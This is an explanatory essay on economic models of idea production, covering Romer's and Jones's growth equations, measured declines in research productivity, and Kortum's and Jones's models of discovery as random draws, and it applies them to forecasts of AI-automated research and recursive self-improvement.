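# Modelling the rate of discovery under automated research and self-improving systems

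## The equation that turns research into ideas

Models of discovery relate research effort to the speed at which useful knowledge grows. Economists built the standard ones in the late 1980s and the 1990s to explain why living standards in rich countries kept rising. AI forecasters now use the same equations to predict what happens to discovery when machines do much of the research, particularly research on AI itself. Some expect AI progress to keep accelerating, while others expect that problems will get harder and offset the extra effort. Much of the disagreement is about the values of two or three parameters in one short equation, and what those parameters stand for.

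### Why ideas are unlike other inputs

The equation starts from the fact that ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for everyone else. An hour of a surgeon's time, by contrast, is rival. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the economist's Nobel prize-winning work, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a recipe for dissolving minerals, salts and sugar in water that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. The same recipe can be used to treat every child, even though each child needs a separate dose.

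Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out the consequence with a factory. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, builds a $10 million plant, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output it needs a second plant and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. Now suppose that 20,000 hours of design work would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same plant could make. A firm that doubles everything, design work included, gets three times the storage: 6 million megabytes a year in place of 2 million. (Romer's text has trillions of megabytes, which looks like a slip for bytes.)

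Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it matters for growth because any number of people can use the same idea at once. An extra computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet did so for everyone who used it. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, so forecasting living standards requires forecasting that total.

### Building the equation

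The technology level, *A*, is the stock of useful knowledge in a field, measured by what it achieves. In manufacturing, the measure could be output per unit of input. In AI, it is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (the computation used to train a model) needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means *A* rose by the same factor on this measure.

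Research effort, *R*, is the total input to research at a given moment, human and machine, in units of equal usefulness. If an AI agent gets through half as much useful research in a year as a person does, two such agents add one unit. The idea production function then gives the rate of new discovery, written *A* with a dot over it:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The constant δ (delta) only sets the scale. The two exponents are elasticities, meaning that each gives the percentage change in output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed.

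The exponent on effort, λ (lambda), is the duplication parameter. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. But teams working at the same time may pursue the same result, so λ may well be below one. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by only 41 per cent.

*A* also appears on the right-hand side, because past discoveries affect present research. They can help it. Romer's example is the inventor of a patented widget, who can stop others from selling widgets but cannot stop them from reading the patent and learning something useful for the next invention. Past discoveries can also hinder, since the easy finds tend to go first. The exponent 1 − β is the net effect, which is simpler to see after dividing both sides by *A* to get the growth rate of technology:

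$$g_A = \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Research productivity is this growth rate divided by the research effort that produced it. With effort held fixed, a one per cent rise in *A* lowers research productivity by β (beta) per cent, so β can be called idea difficulty. Even when β is positive, the absolute rate of discovery can rise with *A*. At β = 0.5, for example, it rises less than proportionally. If β is above one, the absolute rate falls as *A* rises.

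The last quantity is the return to research, *r* = λ/β: how many times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Readers who go to the original papers will meet other letters. Jones often writes φ for 1 − β.)

### Romer's assumption and Jones's correction

Romer's 1990 equation is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0. The growth rate then no longer depends on *A* and equals δ*R*. Constant research effort produces constant growth indefinitely, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

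Strict proportionality to *A* allows unbounded growth, so Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose proportionality partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He also held the supply of skilled people fixed, so nothing inside his model could change the growth rate over time.

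In the real economy, the number of researchers was growing fast. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the time-series evidence from industrialised countries contradicts any model in which a larger research sector means faster growth. *Draft for comment*, an essay on whether harder ideas imply stagnation, quotes his figures for scientists and engineers in research and development in the United States, whose number rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million by 1987. Under Romer's equation, that increase should have raised growth from 2 per cent a year to something like 10 per cent, but no such rise occurred.

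Jones's repair was to let β exceed zero, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, have since reported sharply falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. With β above zero, constant effort gives slowing growth. If growth starts at rate *g*₀ and effort never changes, solving the equation gives a growth rate after *t* years of

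$$g_A(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + \beta g_0 t}$$

Starting from 2 per cent with β = 2, growth falls to 1 per cent after 25 years and to about 0.7 per cent after 50, though knowledge keeps accumulating throughout.

Steady growth therefore needs growing effort, and the equation fixes how much. For the growth rate to stay constant, *R* raised to the power λ must grow exactly as fast as *A* raised to the power β. In growth rates, λ times the growth of *R* must equal β times the growth of *A*, so

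$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} g_R = r \, g_R$$

If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology in a field with *r* = 0.5 grows by 2 per cent a year and doubles about every 35 years. In a field with *r* = 2, it grows by 8 per cent a year and doubles about every 9 years. Growth is steady in both fields even though ideas are getting harder to find. If effort then stops growing (and λ = 1), the growth rate of technology halves within 25 years in both fields, because the halving time depends only on how fast effort had been growing.

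A one-off increase in effort also has a different effect. Suppose *R* doubles overnight and then resumes its 4 per cent growth. In Romer's model, the growth rate would have doubled permanently. With β above zero, growth jumps and then falls back to its old rate, but technology ends up permanently above its old path by a factor of 2 to the power *r* (about 1.4 at *r* = 0.5 and 4 at *r* = 2). Only faster growth in effort gives permanently faster growth in technology. If all researchers are people, effort cannot outgrow the population for ever, so Jones concluded in 1995 that long-run growth depends on population growth. Machine researchers would loosen that limit.

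The steady-state result also makes *r* fairly easy to estimate, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. But this ratio doesn't give λ and β separately. A field with λ = 1 and β = 2 has the same *r* as a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and the two look identical while effort grows steadily. If effort in both suddenly rose tenfold, as it might under automation, growth would jump tenfold in the first field and about threefold in the second. Both would end up at the same level of technology, but the first would get there much faster.

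### Automation, self-improvement and acceleration

The equation helps to distinguish three claims that people who discuss AI research often treat as one: that machines do the research, that a system contributes to its own improvement, and that progress accelerates. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

For example, a field might have constant effort, λ = 1, β = 2 and growth of 2 per cent a year. Machines then replace every researcher and supply ten times the old effort, but they run on a fixed stock of computers and never get better at research. Growth jumps to 20 per cent, then falls every year even though research is fully automated. After 22.5 years it is back at 2 per cent, with technology at 3.2 times its starting level.

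Contributing to one's own improvement is a much weaker condition than automation or acceleration. Engineers have long used old computers to design new ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that a definition requiring only this kind of contribution could include almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

Progress can also speed up without machine researchers when effort grows faster. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) lists writing, printing and digital networks as ways people preserved and shared knowledge. When more contributors work in parallel and each has less to redo, discovery can accelerate in calendar time even though each improvement takes more work than the last.

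Self-sustaining acceleration, the narrower possibility that worries or excites forecasters, is growth in technology that keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and hardware, stay fixed. If *A* affects discovery only through the exponent 1 − β, this requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. In AI research, better AI can also raise *R*, which could sustain acceleration even with a positive β if the effect is large enough. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion", but he didn't establish that the effect would be large enough.

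People usually call all of this "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about what the term means. In a note on the economics paper, METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, finds agreement only that the term involves feedback from a model's capabilities to further improvements. Some writers apply it to any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wants feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and treats compounding gains with humans still choosing the research directions as a separate scenario. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic document, contrasting a "maximalist" version, the autonomous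 successor, with a looser "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI labs begins to compound.

*From Grind to Grasp* sets an even stricter test. Each system in a sequence must help to build the next, and each new system must be better at improving than the one before, either because it needs less work for a similar gain or because it gets a bigger gain from the same resources. This is close to requiring rising research productivity, so a lab whose progress accelerated only because it used more and more computing power for research would fail. The same lab could pass Anthropic's test if it no longer needed people. The confusion is also common in the technical literature. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained of a vocabulary that "conflates fundamentally different ambitions".

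Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. That is evidence of automation, at least of coding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a growing AI share of the work does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. Cunningham and his co-authors stopped using the term for technical purposes and wrote about self-sustaining acceleration instead, which seems right because one could at least measure that.

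### What lies behind beta

β records how much harder the next proportional gain becomes as technology advances. It gives no reason why. For a reason, a modeller has to assume a search space: the set of possible ideas, with their values and their relations to one another. Quite different search spaces can produce the same β. Jones's 2019 review presents the equation with λ = 1 as a simplified version of three separate models from the 1990s, his own and those of Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom.

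*Draft for comment* sketches two of the possible explanations for why discovery gets harder. In Kortum's model, research is a random search, and a new find counts only if it beats the best so far, which happens less often as the best improves. The other explanation is the burden of knowledge. Good ideas may be as plentiful as ever, but researchers must study longer to reach the frontier and specialise more narrowly once there.

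Records of human research could yield the same β under either explanation, the burden of knowledge or the scarcity of good ideas. The difference matters once AI systems do research. An AI system that has absorbed a field's literature can be copied without training each copy from scratch, so if the problem is the burden of knowledge, some of it might go away. If good ideas are simply rare, AI can only search the same pool faster. Cunningham and colleagues don't distinguish between these cases when they combine people, AI researchers and computing power into a single *R*. They state openly that they assume every input interacts with existing knowledge in the same way, which lets them use the history of human research to calibrate the effect of AI inputs.

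β also need not stay constant, though steady exponential growth requires it to. Jones says there is no obvious reason why it should, and compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins alternate with poor ones and the total supply is finite. Some areas of AI research have a known limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If that code already reaches 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double, whatever value of β the earlier gains suggested.

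## The measured fall in research productivity

If β were zero, a constant amount of research would keep technology growing at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this by measuring research and growth over a few decades for computer chips, four crops, several kinds of medical research, a large sample of companies and the whole US economy. Research productivity fell in nearly every case, often by a factor of ten or more. Their 2017 working paper, published as an article in 2020, gives the figures case by case.

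### Measuring effort and growth

The team measured research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of university graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They used spending because a headcount of scientists would leave out laboratories, materials and computers. Clancy, in a review of the evidence for the OECD, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending has quadrupled, but effort is 1,000 researchers in both years.

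Dividing by earnings also makes some allowance for talent. If a growing field has to hire weaker researchers and pays them less, each adds less to the total. The weak point is the earnings series, because the average graduate may become less able as more people go to university. Average earnings would then rise too slowly, and the growth of effort would look too fast. The team repeated the calculations with GDP per person in place of graduate earnings and got similar results.

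They measured research output as the growth rate of whatever a field is trying to improve, such as transistors on a chip or bushels per acre. For the whole economy, they used total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Their baseline sets λ to one.

### From chips to the whole economy

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a regularity known as Moore's law. This is a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Research effort on chips rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity, the growth produced by each unit of effort, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its initial level, a decline of 6.8 per cent a year.

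The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. The researchers added up spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment suppliers, and had to decide how much of each conglomerate's research concerned chips. Weighting every firm's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors gives a factor of only 8, and their broadest count gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, because Intel did just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Leaving out the firms that later declined would therefore have badly exaggerated the fall in productivity.

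Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research effort on better corn seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity fell by a factor of 52. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, effort on corn rose about fivefold and research productivity fell by a factor of 12. Cotton is the only one of the four crops whose research productivity rose on this wider count, by 1.3 per cent a year.

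For medicine, the team measured progress in absolute numbers rather than percentage growth, since life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade. They counted new drugs approved each year and found that research effort had risen ninefold since 1970 while approvals showed little trend. Drug research productivity was down by a factor of 11 in 2007, but had recovered somewhat by 2014, when it was down by a factor of about five. They also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from particular diseases and divided by the number of clinical trials published. For cancer, this figure fell from more than 8 years per 100,000 people per trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But it had risen in the decade before 1985, so discovery in a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

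Case studies could be unrepresentative, so the team turned to listed US companies that report R&D. As a stand-in for ideas, they used growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, which is much cruder than counting transistors. Among 469 firms that they could follow across three decades, research productivity measured by sales growth fell by a factor of 9. About one firm in eight had rising productivity, and hardly any had the constant productivity that Romer's equation predicts.

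In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s while productivity growth gradually declined, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

The narrow and whole-economy measurements each address a weakness in the other. Narrow ones could mislead if most progress comes from new kinds of product, because research on steam engines might yield less just as research on electric motors starts to yield more. The whole-economy figure includes such changes and still falls. That figure could mislead if a larger economy makes more products, with the same amount of research going into each one. The narrow cases rule this out, at least for chips and crops. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that all of the extra research might have gone into improving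 existing products, while a fixed number of researchers kept inventing new ones at an undiminished rate. They think this is unlikely, and they know of no growth model that predicts it.

### A fast fall does not mean hard ideas

It is tempting to read these figures as a ranking of fields by difficulty. On that reading chips, where research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, would be a harder field than the economy as a whole, where it fell by 5.3 per cent. The equation gives the opposite ranking. With λ = 1, research productivity is δ*A* to the power −β, so

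$$\text{yearly fall in research productivity} = \beta \, g_A$$

Research productivity can fall quickly because each step makes the next much harder, or because the field takes many steps. The second reason applies to chips. Chip technology grew by 35 per cent a year, so β is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. Productivity in the whole economy grew by an average of only about 1.5 per cent a year, which puts β above 3. The table gives Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β and the return to research that each implies when λ = 1.

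| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r = 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed US firms, by sales, three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn, seeds and crop protection, 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seeds only, 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.1 |

Research productivity in chips fell so far because so much money went into researching them. Demand for computing grew fast enough to make the extra research worth paying for.

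Forecasts for AI research depend heavily on which row of this table it resembles. When research effort grows by 10 per cent a year, technology grows by 50 per cent a year if AI research resembles chip research, and by 3 per cent if it resembles the economy as a whole. If machines permanently raise research effort tenfold and effort then resumes its old growth rate, technology eventually reaches 10 to the power *r* times its old path, which is 100,000 times in the chip-like case and about twice in the other.

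The two values of β give just as different results when research effort stops growing. If a technology is growing by 35 per cent a year when its research budget stops rising, the β of chips implies that its growth rate takes 14 years to halve and that the technology is 14 times better after ten years. With the β of the whole economy, the growth rate halves in ten months and the technology only about doubles in ten years. There is little reason to think AI resembles either case closely, so forecasters have tried to estimate *r* for AI software directly.

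The ratio λ/β depends little on the assumption that λ = 1. When the team used λ = 0.75 instead, the yearly fall in research productivity shrank from 6.8 to 5.1 per cent for chips and from 5.3 to 4.1 per cent for the economy, and β shrank in proportion.

The choice of measure for *A* matters much more. Transistor density counts transistors per unit of area, but an engineer could instead count them along one edge, and that number grows at half the rate. Research productivity would still fall by 6.8 per cent a year, so β would be 0.4 and *r* would be 2.5 for the same research. Some of the gap between chips and the economy must come from the choice of measure, since nobody knows how many transistors equal a one per cent gain in living standards. An *r* estimated on one measure of AI progress, such as algorithmic efficiency, doesn't carry over to another, such as a benchmark score.

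### Percentages or bushels

Many critics accept the data but reject the test, because they see no reason why a fixed number of researchers should be able to deliver a fixed percentage gain every year. Clancy illustrates the dispute with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. The annual growth rate therefore fell from 1.5 to 1 per cent. By the percentage test, ideas got harder to find, even though the absolute gain each year stayed the same.

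Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a US think tank's comment on an early version of the paper, makes the same complaint about chips. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so the author finds it odd to call research "harder" because that doubling takes 25 times as many people as the first. This 25-fold increase in people is the early version's figure, which was later changed to 18-fold.

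The two camps disagree about which value of β should count as normal. The percentage test is whether β exceeds zero, and the absolute test is whether it exceeds one, above which the absolute gain per unit of effort shrinks as *A* rises. Chips have a β of 0.2, well below one. β is above one for the whole economy, since the absolute gain in productivity per unit of research has dropped more than tenfold since the 1930s.

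Research productivity in corn also fell in absolute terms, on the figures that Bloom and colleagues use. Clancy's example holds all agricultural research constant, but research on corn seeds rose 23-fold, and the bushels gained per unit of that research fell more than twentyfold. Bloom and colleagues already measured medicine in absolute terms, by counting drugs and years of life, and productivity fell there too. So the critics are right about chips, but in most of the other cases their preferred test still shows a fall, though a smaller one.

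Percentages still matter because people usually describe economic growth as a percentage, and sustaining that growth takes percentage gains in technology. Bloom and colleagues therefore define an idea as a proportional improvement, and concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

### Patents, growth and what lies between them

Another objection is that the study measured research and growth but not the ideas that connect them, and blamed the whole fall in productivity on the research. Asterisk magazine gives the example of seed breeding. If breeders produced ever better seeds but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive.

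In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used 45 years of patents from all US firms to try to separate the link between research and patents from the link between patents and growth. Patents per unit of R&D rose on average. The link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its output per worker was positive and fairly steady. The decline appeared as slower firm growth than before, even after allowing for patents.

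Patents vary enormously in quality, and a firm could be filing more of them for smaller inventions. The essay in Asterisk, which discusses the 2025 version of the paper, reports a check that counts only breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. By this measure, firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per R&D dollar as in 1977. The essay concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth, which goes further than the steady link between patents and growth would suggest. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, stays closer to the result and looks for obstacles that affect all firms alike. Its candidates include ideas spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, the workforce growing more slowly, and large firms using political connections to hold off competitors.

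A general drag on firms would most weaken the company results, because they use sales and employment to measure ideas, so the drag would look like a fall in research productivity. It barely affects the chip result, because transistor counts kept doubling on schedule while research effort rose 18-fold, leaving no slowdown in growth for markets to explain. For the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, which such a drag might explain. It could hardly explain the fall by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. If research had not become harder, 23 times the research should have produced 23 times the growth, and the drag would have had to cancel almost all of it.

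The patent results may also be more compatible with a positive β than the paper's title implies. Fort and colleagues describe a steady link between *growth* in patents and growth in productivity. On this relationship, a firm that files the same number of patents every year would get no productivity growth from them. For its patents to keep contributing to growth, the firm must file more each year, and unless patents per dollar keep rising, it must also spend more on research each year. That is very close to what Bloom and colleagues found.

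Other errors could change β without reducing it to zero. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that labour and capital don't explain, and it also changes for reasons unrelated to technology. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who traces part of the US slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving house less. If the statistics had missed half of all technological growth throughout the period, the true growth rate would be twice as high and β would be about 1.7 instead of the paper's 3.4. The US figures for research effort also leave out research done abroad. Chip makers benefit from materials science that they didn't fund, and if they benefited more in the 1970s than later, some of the measured fall reflects the loss of that help. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that they did.

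If there is a drag on firms, the whole-economy β would overstate β for AI research, because an AI laboratory that finds a better training method can use it in its own next model without persuading anyone else to adopt it. The drag would matter much more for how much the rest of the economy gains from AI's discoveries. As EIG argues, a large increase in machine-made ideas might not greatly raise productivity if something other than research is holding firms back.

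### Why the return falls, and what machines would change

If the fall is real, duplication is the easiest explanation to test against the data, because it has its own parameter, λ. But duplication alone can't explain the fall. If β were zero, growth would depend only on *R* to the power λ, and for chips, growth stayed flat while *R* rose 18-fold. This would require λ = 0, meaning that the additional researchers contributed nothing. Bloom and colleagues add that duplication should be worst when research effort jumps within a year, and milder when it grows over decades, as it did here.

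Research effort might also have been misdirected. Established firms may do research mainly to protect their market position, and public funding of basic research has fallen as a share of US GDP. Clancy lists other possible causes, including companies doing less basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the growing use of citations to judge scientists. If these are the causes, the low return on research comes from institutions, and better ones could raise it.

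Machine researchers could increase or reduce duplication. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and may all try the same thing first, which would lower λ. But they can also share results immediately and follow a common plan, which people in rival laboratories can't. History offers little evidence about which effect will be larger, because no human research community has been made of copies. Misdirection looks easier to predict, because a company that directs its human researchers to protect its market share will probably direct its machines to do the same.

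The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) proposed the burden of knowledge as an explanation. In 2009 he documented that inventors were getting older at their first patent and research teams were getting larger, which he took as signs that reaching the frontier requires more and more learning.

The burden can act through long training or through narrow expertise. If researchers start work at 30 instead of 25 and retire at 65, each career loses five years out of 40, so the same population supplies an eighth less research. That loss is small beside a factor of 18 or 41, and it wouldn't show up as lower research productivity, because R&D budgets include researchers only once they are at work. The burden would therefore have to produce the measured fall through narrow expertise. If a problem that one person could once solve now takes six specialists, productivity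 drops sixfold, and more if the six spend much of their time explaining things to each other.

Machines would escape much of this burden, because every copy of a model knows many specialities. If the burden accounts for much of the historical β, then for machine researchers β should be lower and *r* higher than the values estimated from human research. Some burden would remain, because developers have to train new models as the research frontier moves, and much of what specialists know comes from practice and isn't written down where a model could learn it.

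If researchers find the best ideas first, copying AI systems helps much less, though machines might search where people never looked. This explanation fits the chip data well, since it implies that research gets harder as technology advances, and chips advanced faster than any other field while their research productivity fell fast.

Evidence from science itself is consistent with both this explanation and the burden of knowledge. Clancy reports that before the 1970s nearly 90 per cent of Nobel prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine went to work published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half now. Patents also cite older science than they used to. Recent discoveries may be less valuable because the great ones have already been made, or they may take longer to master and put to use.

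The claim that the best ideas go first is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify how quickly good ideas become rarer. If they ran out quickly enough, even exponentially growing effort couldn't have kept chips improving at a steady 35 per cent a year for four decades. They must become rarer at a particular pace, so that 18 times the effort produces the same proportional gain as before. That pace depends on the tail of the pool of remaining ideas, the rare ones of very high value.

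## Discovery as random draws from a pool of ideas

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models research as random draws from a pool of possible production techniques. Each unit of research effort yields one draw, and each technique has a value, such as output per hour of work. Firms use only the best technique found so far, so a draw is useful only if it beats that technique. Such a draw is called a record, and its inventor patents it.

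Kortum wanted to explain why research employment in the United States had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, the flow of patents depends only on how many draws researchers are making and how many they have already made. The growth those patents bring depends on the upper tail of the distribution of ideas in the pool.

### The odds of a record

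After *N* independent draws, the next one sets a record with probability 1/(*N* + 1), because the highest of the *N* + 1 values is equally likely to be in any position. The tenth draw therefore has a one in ten chance of being a record, and the millionth has a one in a million chance. This holds for any distribution, as long as the draws are independent, come from the same pool and never tie.

The expected number of records in *N* draws is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*N*, which is about 0.58 more than the natural logarithm of *N*. On average, the first million draws produce about 14 records, and the next 99 million produce fewer than five more.

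This is enough to explain why patenting has stayed flat. If research effort has grown by 4 per cent a year for a long time, each year's draws amount to about 4 per cent of the *N* draws ever made. Each draw has about a 1/*N* chance of being a record, so a given product gets about 0.04 records a year, or one every 25 years. This rate is the same with a thousand researchers or a million, because the extra draws only offset each draw's lower chance of being a record. Companies keep paying for more researchers because a patent is worth more in a larger economy.

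### What a record is worth

Let *T*(*x*) be the share of ideas in the pool with a value above *x*. The probability that none of *N* independent draws exceeds *x* is

$$(1 - T(x))^N$$

On average, one idea in *N* exceeds the value *x* at which *T*(*x*) = 1/*N*. For any large *N*, the probability that none of *N* draws exceeds this value is about 37 per cent. The best of *N* draws usually lies near it, so solving *T*(*x*) = 1/*N* for *x* shows roughly how the best idea improves as the draws accumulate.

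In a pool with a Pareto tail, also called a power law, *T*(*x*) equals *x* to the power −α. If α is 2, ideas that are twice as valuable are four times as rare, and the value of the best of *N* draws is about the square root of *N*. Increasing the number of draws from one million to 100 million therefore raises the value of the best idea from about 1,000 to about 10,000.

An exponential tail is much thinner. If the average value is 1, each additional unit of value makes ideas about 2.7 times rarer at every level. The best of *N* draws is then about the natural logarithm of *N*, which rises from 13.8 to 18.4 as *N* grows from 1 million to 100 million.

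If the ideas in the pool have a maximum value, more draws can only bring the best idea found closer to that maximum. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, making a hundred times as many draws might shrink the average gap from a millionth to a hundred-millionth, which nobody using the technique would notice.

The table adds a lognormal tail, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve (here with a standard deviation of 1).

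| Tail | Best of 1 million draws | Best of 100 million draws | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| Lognormal | 116 | 274 | 2.4 times |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 1.3 times |
| Ceiling at 1 | 0.999999 | 0.99999999 | almost none |

All four pools produce the same average number of records over this range, about 4.6. Under the Pareto tail, a typical record multiplies the best value by 1.65, so 4.6 records multiply it by ten. Under the exponential tail, a record adds 1 on average, however high the best value already is, so the percentage gain tends to shrink as the best value rises.

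Constant patenting is consistent with constant growth only if new records are, on average, the same percentage improvement at every level of technology. Kortum (1994) proved in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the work, that only the Pareto distribution has this property. With an exponent of 2, a quarter of the ideas above a given level are also above twice that level, whether the level is 1,000 or 10,000. Under the exponential tail, that share falls from one in 150 at a level of 5 to one in 22,000 at a level of 10.

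### The tail exponent is beta

If the technology level *A* is the value of the best idea, a Pareto tail makes *A* equal to *N* to the power 1/α. Each unit of research effort makes one draw, so *N* rises by *R* each year. Differentiating gives

$$\dot{A} = \frac{1}{\alpha} N^{1/\alpha - 1} R = \frac{1}{\alpha} R \, A^{1-\alpha}$$

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = α, so in Kortum's model idea difficulty is the tail exponent and the return to research *r* is 1/α. Past discoveries hinder research only by raising the standard that a new idea must beat.

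For the exponential tail, the same steps give β = 1 + *A*, which rises from 14.8 after a million draws to 19.4 after 100 million. If research effort grows steadily, technology then improves by a fixed amount each year, so its growth rate falls towards zero. Forecasters who hold β constant are therefore assuming something close to a Pareto tail, usually without saying so.

For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.4 would mean that an idea twice as valuable is about 11 times as rare. Kortum cites econometric estimates that imply a much thinner tail. They generally find that a 1 per cent rise in the stock of past research raises productivity by less than 0.1 per cent, which implies an exponent above 10. With a return that low, industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of productivity growth in his model. Bloom and colleagues attribute all productivity growth to research,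 and this choice explains much of the disagreement over β.

The model fits computer chips poorly if all their improvements are drawn from a single pool. A β of 0.2 would then mean an exponent of 0.2, and a typical record would multiply transistor density by about 150 and occur once in 14 years, whereas real chips improved in small, frequent steps. However, a chip depends on many technologies that engineers improve separately. If there are ten, each with its own pool and an exponent of 2, and their gains multiply, the β of the whole chip is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. A typical record is then a gain of 65 per cent in one of the ten. A technology can therefore have a low β because it has many parts to improve, even if no single part has an unusually rich pool.

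### Recipes in place of single ideas

Economists usually derive Pareto distributions, such as those of city sizes or incomes, from a growth process, but Kortum had to assume one at the start. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022; journal version 2023), Charles Jones asked whether growth requires such a strong assumption. He also wanted to incorporate the old observation that new ideas are often combinations of existing ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press.

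In his model, an idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of *n* ingredients, so there are 2ⁿ possible recipes. With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes, and with 40 there are about 1.1 trillion. Each recipe's value is a random draw, and people use the best one.

If the values of recipes have an exponential tail of mean 1, the best recipe is worth about the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is 0.69*n* for *n* ingredients. That is 13.9 for 20 ingredients and 27.7 for 40. Value is proportional to the number of ingredients, so if that number grows by 2 per cent a year, technology does too. Jones's subtitle calls this a "combinatorial march down an exponential tail", because good recipes become rare exponentially fast but the number of recipes grows fast enough to compensate.

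The number of ingredients researchers add each year is proportional to *R* to the power λ times *n* to the power φ (phi). Since *A* is proportional to *n* under the exponential tail, β equals 1 − φ. If each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year, λ and β are both 1, and so is *r*. With the thinner tail of a bell curve, *A* grows only with the square root of *n*, which doubles β to 2. Jones's model therefore has the same idea production function as Kortum's, although the two pools have very different tails.

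Growth is steady only if the distribution's tail is neither too thin nor too thick. If the tail is thin enough, as in Jones's example of the Gompertz distribution, even this many draws raise the value of the best recipe by only a fixed amount a year. If the tail is thicker than exponential, growth can explode. Under a Pareto tail with exponent 2, going from 20 to 40 ingredients would raise the value of the best recipe from 1,000 to a million. Under a lognormal tail, the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

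The model's weak point is the number of recipes somebody has to evaluate. If a cookbook already has 40 ingredients, the forty-first adds 1.1 trillion new recipes, and the next adds twice as many. If a researcher could test only a fixed number of recipes a year, the number tested would grow no faster than total research effort, and under a thin tail the growth rate would fall back toward zero. The model works only if the average effort spent on each recipe roughly halves with each new ingredient.

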